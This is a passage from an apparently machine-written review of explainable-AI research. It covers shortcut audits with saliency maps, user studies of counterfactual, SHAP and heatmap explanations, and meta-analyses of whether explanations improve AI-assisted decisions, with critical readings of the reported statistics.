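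An auditor can use the same method to look for discrimination, by changing only an applicant's sex or race. If the decision changes, the model uses that attribute. In their law school example, Wachter and colleagues found a dependence on race in a similar way.

A decision that stays the same when the applicant's sex is changed proves much less. The loan model has no entry for sex, so changing it can't affect the score. Suppose that all the applicants earn €40,000, owe €20,000 and have no guarantor. The model approves those with at least two years in the job and refuses the rest. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men have been in their jobs for less than two years, the model refuses women at twice the rate of men. An auditor therefore needs to compare refusal rates as well, and then ask whether the two-year rule is justified. Importance scores don't show this difference either. One participant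 in the survey by Kaur and colleagues looked at the top features on a plot and decided that ethnic or gender bias had little effect on the model.

Sex and race are harder to edit in medical images, where the signs of them may be spread over the whole picture. Cooke and colleagues suggest using edited X-rays for fairness tests but leave this for future work. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use saliency maps from three networks instead. One is the network under audit. The second learns to predict the protected attribute, and the third learns the original task from data balanced between the groups. They divide each image into a grid, rank the squares by attribution, and calculate

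Shortcut score = correlation(audited map − part predicted by balanced map, attribute map − part predicted by balanced map)

A high score means that the audited network and the attribute network emphasise the same regions, even after allowing for what the balanced network emphasises. The score helps the auditor decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence than a counterfactual test because two networks can use different information from the same part of an image. The auditor also has to choose the attribute in advance and have data labelled with it.

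### Searching many images at once

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) criticise most saliency-map audits for examining images one by one and assuming that people can see the shortcut. One improvement is to combine the maps for thousands of images and look for patterns. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that this detects shortcuts even when they occur in only a small fraction of images. The 2026 method from Achara and colleagues sorts images into groups with similar maps. Some groups contained a large share of the network's errors, so an auditor could inspect those first.

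Delzer and Bender had less success with SpRAy, an established method that also groups similar maps. SpRAy performed poorly when the shortcut was complex or when very few training images lacked it. Those few images matter most because they show what the network does without the shortcut.

New benchmarks let researchers vary the strength of a planted fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to a chosen proportion of the dog photographs in a training set, then puts the same patch on photographs of ships. As the proportion rises, the network misclassifies more of the ships as dogs, so researchers can see how strong a shortcut has to be before a method finds it. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) plants shortcuts in images of skin lesions, but uses them to test ways of correcting a network.

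The evidence for open-ended searches of images is still weak. Researchers have used synthesis tools and grouped maps to find shortcuts, but mostly ones that had been planted or were already known. None of these experiments tested plots, importance scores and counterfactuals on the same faults. Anything these searches find therefore still needs a counterfactual test.

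## Helping people understand and predict a model

Researchers rarely check whether explanations help anyone understand a model. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation on people. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

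Counterfactual methods have a better record. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 of them and reports that 21% had been tested on users. User studies had compared only seven of the methods with a rival. The 7% that *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives as the share of methods tested on users refers to these seven comparisons.

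### Tests of understanding

People can believe they understand a model when they don't, so tests are more convincing when people have to predict the model's output. One such test is forward simulation. In another, *counterfactual simulation*, people see one input with its output and then predict the output for a changed version of that input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which people have to change one feature themselves so that the output changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to explanations of language models.

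Suppose someone has studied an explanation of the loan refusal and must predict the decision for an applicant who earns €50,000, owes €30,000, has been in the job for one year and has no guarantor. The decision surface for people new to their jobs shows that the model requires an income of €60,000 at that debt, so it refuses. The counterfactual "€10,000 less debt" doesn't help much, because it describes a different point. But the surface will mislead a reader who also applies it to someone with two years in the job. With the same income and debt, that person scores 7 and gets the loan.

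### What readers take from each kind of explanation

Xuan and colleagues compared all three families in one experiment. They recruited 200 people in the UK, of whom 79% knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models predicted whether someone had a high risk of a disease, using measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index. Everyone saw four explanations in random order:

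- a bar chart of each feature's importance to the whole model
- a decision surface for two features of one patient, with the other features fixed
- a counterfactual for one patient, written as text and generated with FACE
- the model itself, as a formula or a tree.

Each explanation was about a different patient and supposedly a different disease, so that people couldn't apply what they had learned from earlier ones.

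Participants then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to one of them, such as whether raising a patient's glucose to 135 would change the prediction. It didn't contain enough information to judge the other, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For example, a surface for glucose and body mass index doesn't show whether those two features influenced the result more than the other five.

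| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. On the statements that went beyond the explanation, readers of surfaces and importance charts did worse than that, so they were drawing conclusions the explanation didn't support. Readers of counterfactuals did only slightly better than a third.

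People tended to assume, wrongly, that the two features in a surface or a counterfactual were the most important ones. They also inferred from an importance chart how a feature affected a particular prediction, for instance that a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. In the loan model, debt had a positive permutation importance of 2.5, although more debt lowers the score.

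Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On statements that the explanation could settle, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On the other statements, for feature importance and for the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't draw one. The difference wasn't significant for surfaces and counterfactuals. People also rated surfaces and importance charts as easier to understand than counterfactuals, so a high rating for ease isn't evidence that readers know an explanation's limits.

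The counterfactual may have led on those statements because it confused people, rather than because they understood its limits. Someone who finds an explanation confusing may answer "cannot infer" to both statements, which would lower the first score and raise the second. The least confident participants chose that answer only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times out of eight compared with 1.88. This makes confusion a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out for counterfactuals in particular.

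A bigger problem is that each family had its own format. Xuan and colleagues used the usual format for each, because a shared one would have made some of them worse. As a result, the experiment can't separate the effect of a counterfactual from the effect of reading a sentence instead of a plot. The importance chart also described the whole model, while the surface and the counterfactual described one patient. The statements participants judged differed too.

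Other experiments have varied the format of feature attributions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust*, Rago, Vivek and colleagues (2024) explained a cancer-risk calculator with SHAP and with occlusion, which here resets one feature at a time to a healthy patient's value. People generally preferred occlusion shown as text to SHAP shown as a chart. When both were shown as charts, there was little evidence of a preference and no detectable difference in how well people understood them.

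In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed 546 people SHAP values as bar charts, waterfall plots (bars laid end to end) or force plots, which set the positive and negative shares against each other. People understood bar charts and waterfall plots equally well, even on questions about how the shares add up, which waterfall plots are designed to show. They seemed to understand force plots less well.

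Neither experiment included surfaces or counterfactuals, so nobody knows how much of the 32-point gap between those two kinds of explanation comes from the format. One way to find out would be to draw the counterfactual as an arrow on the surface.

### Predicting the model's next output

Xuan and colleagues mostly tested whether people could read an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model. They worked with 32 students who had taken a course in computing or statistics, and two neural networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted income from census records. The forward test had four stages:

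1. Students study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new cases again.

Hase and Bansal measured the effect of explanations as the change in students' accuracy between two rounds of predicting a model's output. They kept the explained examples separate from the test cases because an explanation such as LIME's includes a predicted output, which would give the answer away. They also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the true answer.

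The study compared five kinds of explanation. The first is LIME, and the second is Anchor, which gives short rules. The third shows the steps from the input to a nearby counterfactual. The fourth, the prototype method, uses a different network, which classifies each case by its similarity to typical examples and shows the most similar one. The fifth combines the other four. The table pools the forward and counterfactual tests and gives the change in percentage points.

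| Explanation | Census records (70.7% correct before) | Film reviews (62.7% correct before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant, and even that is fairly weak evidence. If none of the methods worked and the ten comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. Practice may also account for part of any gain, because everyone saw the explanations in the second round. But most estimates were uncertain by 9 points or more in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

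The counterfactual steps added only 2.5 points in counterfactual simulation, where they might have been expected to help most, and that gain could be due to chance. The prototype method added 9.5 points there, the only significant gain when Hase and Bansal analysed the two kinds of test separately.

Xuan and colleagues suggest preventing over-interpretation by showing explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as an importance chart next to a counterfactual. One reason for caution is that the combined explanation didn't clearly improve students' predictions on either dataset, even though they gave it some of the highest ratings. In general, students' ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation.

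In an experiment cited by *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), attributions that highlighted parts of a picture also didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture.

### Counterfactuals compared with reasons

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) provides better evidence that counterfactuals teach people something. Its 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, drinking time, weight, sex and whether the person had a full stomach. During training, participants guessed the app's answer for each case and then saw the correct one. One group also saw counterfactuals, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. A second group saw causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank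 5 units", and a third saw only the outcome. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for new people, without feedback or explanations.

People who had seen counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who had seen only outcomes, but no more accurately than those who had seen causal explanations. They were more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more than the causal group did. The causal sentence works like an importance list with one entry, because it names a feature that mattered but doesn't give a change that would have altered the outcome. That seems to have been enough for people to learn how the app worked.

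Participants also learned more easily from explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, than from ones about quantities, such as weight. Most counterfactual methods don't distinguish between the two. A lender could apply this finding by writing "if you had passed two years in your job" instead of giving a number of months.

Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study of an app for insulin doses, in which rule-based explanations made people feel they understood the system better but didn't improve their predictions.

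### Cases near the decision boundary

The cases people most want explained are often close calls, where attributions may be hardest to read. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people with a technical background either LIME or SHAP explanations of a network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. They replaced the feature names with codes because people in a trial run had relied on their own beliefs about things like crime instead of reading the explanations.

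Participants studied three homes with explanations, then answered questions about how each feature affected the prediction for two others. With SHAP, the average score was 8.18 for a home that the network classified confidently and 5.55 for one near the boundary. With LIME, the scores did not differ significantly. Of 20 participants asked which home was harder, 15 chose the confidently classified one, but none of those 15 answered all the questions about the home near the boundary correctly. Since there was only one home of each kind, the drop in score may partly reflect something particular to those two homes.

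Participants found it even harder to predict the network's mistakes. For two homes that the network had misclassified, SHAP users predicted its output correctly in 15 of 44 attempts and LIME users in 20 of 48. Random guessing among the three classes would be correct about a third of the time. After Jalali and colleagues added explanations of counterfactual and misclassified examples, SHAP users were correct in 23 of 44 attempts and LIME users in 31 of 48. Some of this improvement may have come from familiarity, because participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes.

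The interviews revealed that people mistook small effects for large ones when reading the SHAP charts. Each home's chart had its own scale, so the bars looked long even when every feature had a small effect. Drawing all the charts on one scale would prevent this.

### Pictures of a network's units

Researchers can test feature visualisations in the same way, by asking people to predict what activates a unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) gave people reference images for part of a network and asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same part, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also more accurate with photographs when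 they saw only one reference image. With a single synthetic image, they were right 65% of the time.

Synthetic pictures are therefore informative, but photographs found by simply searching a collection are more so. The task was also relatively easy, because people only had to pick out the image with the strong response. It doesn't show that they could predict the moderate responses most images cause, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that synthetic pictures guarantee very little about those.

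### How people draw counterfactuals

Most counterfactual searches look for the smallest change, on the assumption that people find such explanations natural. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* tested this by having people make their own counterfactuals. The materials included 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. Each of 42 students saw the network's label and the correct one, and edited the image "to help the program correctly label" it. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes.

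People, even those trying to change as little as possible, changed the images much more than three of the four algorithms did, including Wachter's method. In a small pilot with drawings of objects, the network labelled a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades to correct the label, while the algorithms altered a few pixels almost invisibly. The fourth algorithm, REVISE, changed the digits about as much as people did, but the network was less confident in the new labels. Its average confidence, measured with some of its units switched off at random, was 0.94 for the human edits, 0.33 for REVISE and between 0.59 and 0.66 for the other algorithms.

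The human results average all the participants' edits to each image, which may have made them look more typical than any one person's drawing. The instructions also matter, because someone who adds rotor blades is showing what a helicopter looks like rather than what would change this network's label. A tiny edit that changes the label may look meaningless, but it locates the network's decision boundary more accurately. The experiment is good evidence that people don't produce minimal changes, but it didn't test whether human-like counterfactuals would help anyone predict the network.

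### Whether faithfulness reaches the reader

Developers often choose between attribution methods using faithfulness metrics, such as deletion, and assume that a method with a better score will help people understand the model better. Baer and colleagues review three studies that found little support for this. Colin and colleagues had people learn from saliency maps and then predict a model's outputs. People's accuracy had no clear link with the maps' scores, and on some datasets they did worse with the maps that scored higher. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between such scores and how well people classified images with a model's help. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map and found that which was best depended on whether they were judged by faithfulness metrics, people's ratings or people's performance.

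None of these tests isolated the effect of faithfulness. The maps also differed in appearance and complexity, and their scores were often close together. People could also recognise many of the objects without a map.

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems with artificial data. Each case was a randomly wandering curve of 200 points, with a peak or a valley added over 30 of them. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The curves had other bumps of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the added peak or valley. They still had to work out for themselves that its shape determined the class.

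Baer and colleagues divided the 200 participants into four groups. One group saw heatmaps that highlighted the right region. The other three saw heatmaps with the highlighted region shifted sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right one. All participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

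| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, so faithfulness mattered. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because accuracy at 85% could plausibly be anywhere from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. A steady decline fits the figures almost as well, since people with 70% correct heatmaps were already close to guessing and their accuracy could not fall much further.

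Individual results varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others were near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% correct or less, nobody got more than 15 right. Only 12 of those 23 successful participants could describe the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two described none, so a person can predict a model well without being able to say how it works.

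People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct ones. These ratings of understanding were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

The percentages in this experiment measure overlap with a known region, so they can't be converted into a deletion score or used as a target for one. Real attributions also go wrong in other ways, such as by scattering importance over many irrelevant features. Every group had a heatmap, so the results don't show whether the poor heatmaps were merely useless or distracted people from a pattern they might have found alone. To decide whether a more faithful method is worth adopting, a developer could run a similar test on the real model, with one group for each method and another that sees no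 explanations.

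## Helping people decide when to follow a model's advice

Someone who can predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when that output is wrong. In the loan example, a loan officer who sees the model's refusal has to judge whether the applicant would repay, and the refusal is only evidence about that. An explanation can help if the officer knows something the model doesn't, for instance that the applicant has done the same work for ten years and only changed employer last year. If the explanation mentions the short time in the job, the officer has a reason to overrule the refusal. An officer without this knowledge may find the refusal more convincing because of the explanation, even when the refusal is a mistake.

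### Separating the explanation from the advice

Researchers test whether explanations help people decide when to follow a model's advice by giving them a series of cases with that advice and counting how many they decide correctly. The useful comparison is between people who see the advice with explanations and people who see the same advice without them. If the comparison group gets no help at all, the advice alone could account for any difference.

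Average accuracy can still mislead. For a yes-or-no decision,

Accuracy = q × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − q) × (1 − share of wrong advice followed)

where q is the share of the advice that is right. Suppose q is 80% and people follow 70% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy is 62%. If an explanation persuades them to follow 80% of all advice, their accuracy rises to 68%, but they are no better at spotting mistakes and their over-reliance has increased. With advice that is right only half the time, the same explanation would leave their accuracy at 50%.

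Researchers choose how often the model's advice is correct in an experiment, so they can unintentionally make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful. They can avoid this by reporting separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. An explanation helps people decide *when* to follow advice only if it widens the gap between these two rates.

### A small average effect

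*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment's effect is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of individual people's accuracy. Advice with an explanation had an effect of 0.52 compared with no help, but only 0.09 compared with advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of about 1.4 points.

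| Experiments | Effect compared with advice alone | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attribution or importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The intervals show how uncertain each average is. They are not evidence that attribution works better than counterfactuals, even though the attribution interval excludes zero and the counterfactual interval doesn't. The counterfactual interval is nearly three times as wide and includes effects well above 0.11. Haag tested the difference between the three types directly and found a p-value of 0.49, so differences at least this large would turn up about half the time even if all three types worked equally well.

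Haag's categories are also broad. The counterfactual group includes rules from Anchor, which describe changes that would *not* alter the output. No category covers plots of how a model's output varies, so the analysis leaves out most visualisations.

Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Explanations had no significant effect in the 17 low-risk experiments. The effect was largest in the four high-risk ones, and leaving those out reduces the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag also counted experiments as low-risk if their only shortcoming was the lack of a plan published in advance. However, a standard test showed no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

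An effect this small is hard to detect in a single experiment. With two groups and the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Most experiments have a few dozen people per group, so we should expect conflicting results even if explanations always have the same small effect.

To keep the results comparable, Haag left out several kinds of experiment, including those in which the same people worked under several conditions, those that showed the explanation only after the decision, and those whose results couldn't be expressed as right or wrong decisions. Haag also couldn't examine the effect of the model's accuracy, because too few articles reported it. The average gain of 0.09 could therefore come partly from people following more of the advice in general, as in the calculation above.

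### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation on loan applications. Their 288 participants, most of whom knew little about lending, accepted or rejected eight applications after practising on eight others with feedback. One group had no help. A second saw the model's advice, its confidence in that advice, and its 83% accuracy on test data. The other four groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: three similar past applications, SHAP values as a bar chart, a rule from Anchor, or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

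The advice was right in only five of the eight cases, because Cau and Spano wanted to see whether people would follow bad advice. The table averages the results for the five groups that saw advice.

| Advice | Model's confidence | Cases | Followed the advice | Decided correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | High | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% | 21% |
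| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% | 28% |

People followed 77% of the model's wrong advice but only 69% of its right advice. They decided about 52% of the cases correctly, but would have got 62.5% right by always following the model. The model's confidence partly explains this, because high confidence made people more likely to follow the advice and accompanied two of the model's three mistakes. A lender that displays a confidence figure should therefore first check that the model is right more often when its confidence is high.

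Cau and Spano report in their abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5 and SHAP by about 1.4, but both figures are relative to people who had no AI advice. The p-values, 0.015 and 0.035, were also above the 0.01 threshold they had set. When they compared the groups in pairs, they found no significant differences in accuracy.

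The coefficients from an exploratory analysis that separated right from wrong advice imply that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the advice was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. These figures fit better with people rejecting more of the wrong advice, which is what a lender would want from an explanation. Cau and Spano instead describe the result as greater reliance on correct advice, but in this task that would have raised the odds of a correct decision when the advice was right. The comparison was again with people who saw no advice, and it rests on three mistakes by one model.

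People rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP charts. The similar applications were laid out almost identically to the counterfactuals, in a table of three cases with the differences highlighted. The similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, so if the counterfactuals did help, the layout is unlikely to be the reason.

Cau and Spano review other experiments in which different methods worked better. Wang and Yin tested feature importance, feature contributions, similar cases and counterfactuals on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. For people with some knowledge of the subject, feature contributions did best on a set of goals that included understanding the model and trusting it to the right degree. In an income-prediction task by Chen, Liao and others, similar examples improved accuracy compared with no AI, but only when the AI's advice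 was right. Attributions tended to increase over-reliance when the advice was wrong.

### House prices and counterfactual intervals

Röber and colleagues tested counterfactual intervals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value, in an experiment with 236 participants. The participants estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help. One group saw only the model's prediction, and the others also saw SHAP values, single-point counterfactuals or counterfactual intervals. The counterfactuals showed what would have to be different about the house for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower.

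The abstract calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean every participant tried every kind of explanation, but the methods section describes random assignment to one of four groups. With separate groups, differences between people add more noise to the comparison.

Participants first estimated 20 prices while viewing the model's prediction and their assigned explanation, and saw the true price after each estimate. The table shows, on a standardised scale, how much smaller each group's errors were than those of the group without explanations.

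| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single-point counterfactual | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| Counterfactual interval | 0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only intervals did significantly better than no explanation. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior to the other types, but the differences between the types weren't significant. Intervals reduced errors by only 0.041 more than single points did. The experiment suggests that intervals are promising, but it doesn't establish that they are better than ordinary counterfactuals.

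In the second stage, people saw another 20 houses without the model's predictions and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. The groups did about equally well on both, so any benefit from the intervals in the first stage didn't carry over.

For the last 30 houses, people chose whether to give their own estimate or let the model decide. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, except when three of the ten features were hidden. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust. Choosing the model was sensible on average, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the model's accuracy stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether people who had seen intervals would notice a bad model and stop relying on it.

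### Mushrooms and robots

Explanations have done better in experiments on mushroom picking, where a wrong decision could be fatal in real life. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* describes an online experiment in which 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt with advice from an image classifier. Participants were given explanations, a short lesson, both or neither. The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps and photographs of similar mushrooms. People who saw them were better at judging which mushrooms were edible and deciding which to pick. The same was true when 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival played a version of the game in an artificial forest.

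Since people saw heatmaps and photographs together, neither experiment could show which had helped. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested them separately with 501 people, along with a third explanation, the concepts that units in the network had detected. The photographs of similar mushrooms improved decisions the most. This makes sense because people can compare a photograph with the mushroom they have found, whereas a heatmap's bright patch on the cap doesn't show whether the mushroom is poisonous.

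The results also varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations helped most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one. An average over all the mushrooms doesn't show this variation, and a different selection of mushrooms could have changed which explanation performed best.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found no such benefit. They asked 286 people common-sense questions about imaginary characters and showed them suggested answers that appeared to come from a series of robots. Five of the 14 suggestions in the main part of the study were wrong. One group saw no explanations, and seven others each saw a different kind, including feature importance scores and counterfactuals. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, in how often they accepted the suggestions, or in how long they took.

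Their opinions did differ. On a 30-question survey about how understandable and useful the explanations were, counterfactuals averaged 177, feature importance 167 and no explanation 158. Among these three, only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was significant. People's ratings correlated at 0.56 with their trust in the robots but only 0.15 with their accuracy, so ratings were again a poor guide to usefulness.

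The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because each group had only about 36 people. Silva and colleagues also wrote every explanation by hand to support the suggestion, even when the suggestion was wrong. Explanations that make every answer look well supported give people no reason to doubt the wrong ones. Explanations computed from a real model may sometimes look odd when the model makes a mistake, which could alert the user.

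### Wrong explanations for right advice

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied how such explanations affect people who later have to work without help. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings without help, then 12 under one of four conditions, then six more on their own. The language model GPT-4o provided the advice and explanations. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to write explanations that didn't match its classification, for example by describing features of a different style.

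| Help with the 12 buildings | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.3% |
| Advice alone | 65.4% |
| Advice with a correct explanation | 72.5% |
| Advice with a wrong explanation | 63.3% |

People who had seen wrong explanations did worse afterwards than those who had seen correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this difference significant, but the p-value was 0.085, above the usual limit of 0.05. The scores of people who had seen wrong explanations and people who had seen only the advice differed by just two points, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence was slightly stronger when people described the three styles in their own words. A language model graded these descriptions, and people who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046).

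Spitzer and colleagues also report that wrong explanations lowered accuracy while people still had the advice. They cite an earlier bird-identification experiment in which wrong explanations misled non-experts about when to rely on the AI. These were written explanations, so the results don't directly apply to heatmaps or counterfactuals. But unreliable attributions could also mislead loan officers who see them every day. The officers might make the right lending decisions with the model's help while learning false ideas about who repays.

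### How much an explanation could help

If an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may be a poor explanation, or there may have been little to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to tell these apart. They define a decision by the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and a score for each combination of the two. From data on how the states relate to the features, they calculate three quantities:

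Best possible gain = R(features) − R(nothing)

Gain still available = R(features) − R(people's decisions)

Actual gain = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

Here R is the highest average score an ideal decision-maker could achieve using only the information in the brackets. "People's decisions" are the ones they make without the explanation.

Suppose a loan officer scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and 60% of applicants would repay. Someone who knew only that rate would do best by approving everyone, for an average score of 0.6. If the features divide applicants into two equal groups, in which 90% and 30% would repay, approving the first group and refusing the second raises the average to (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. The best possible gain from using the features is therefore 0.2. If the officers' own decisions average 0.7, and an ideal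 decision-maker who saw only those decisions could do no better than copy them, the gain still available is 0.1. An explanation that raises the officers' average to 0.72 provides a fifth of that remaining gain.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features:

R(features, output, explanation) = R(features, output)

The explanation comes from the features and the model's output, so it can't contain new information about whether the applicant will repay. It can help only because people don't make full use of the features. When people know things the model doesn't, such as the applicant's ten years of similar work, the limit is higher. Guo and colleagues estimate it by including people's decisions alongside the features.

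They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews and did badly without explanations, which left plenty of room to improve. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The intervals for LIME and random highlighting overlap, which means that much of LIME's benefit may have had nothing to do with which words the model used. Without the random highlights for comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole benefit to the explanation.

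In the second experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. They were already good at this, and most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what their own decisions already reflected. The explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues note that their calculation would have predicted this before the experiment. Researchers could save a lot of effort by first testing a small group without explanations and calculating how much improvement is still possible.

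In the last demonstration, an audit, a language model (Qwen3-14B) stood in for people and decided whether someone had trained another model on toxic comments. It used between one and five of the most important patterns that a sparse autoencoder had found in that model's activity. An ideal decision-maker would benefit from up to three patterns and gain almost nothing from more. Qwen3-14B gained 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with one, two, three, four and five patterns respectively, far less than was possible. The experiment shows how to measure unused information, but human auditors might use the patterns better or worse.

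Guo and colleagues also cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to the quality of AI-assisted decisions. Their method suggests a reason to be careful with such averages, which combine tasks where an explanation could help with tasks where nothing could.

### Why the experiments disagree

One explanation is that tasks differ in how easily people can check the advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of experiments on advised decisions, lists five maze-solving studies by Vasconcelos and others, with 731 people in total. The studies varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a correct answer. According to Spitzer and colleagues, Vasconcelos and others concluded that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the advice easier to verify.

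Fok and Weld have argued that an explanation can improve people's decisions only if it lets them verify the advice. Someone can do this for a maze by tracing the suggested route to see whether it reaches the exit, but it is hard to do for loans. Running the loan model again can confirm a counterfactual but can't show whether the applicant would repay. Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld because information that doesn't settle the answer can still prompt people to use what they know. The explanation in the opening example didn't let the loan officer verify the refusal, but it drew attention to the fact that mattered.

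When a model is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more often will tend to improve their decisions. The intervals in the house-price experiment may have helped in this way, if people who saw them moved their estimates closer to the model's. In Cau and Spano's experiment, people who always followed the advice would have been right in only 62.5% of cases, so persuading them to follow it more often could help much less.

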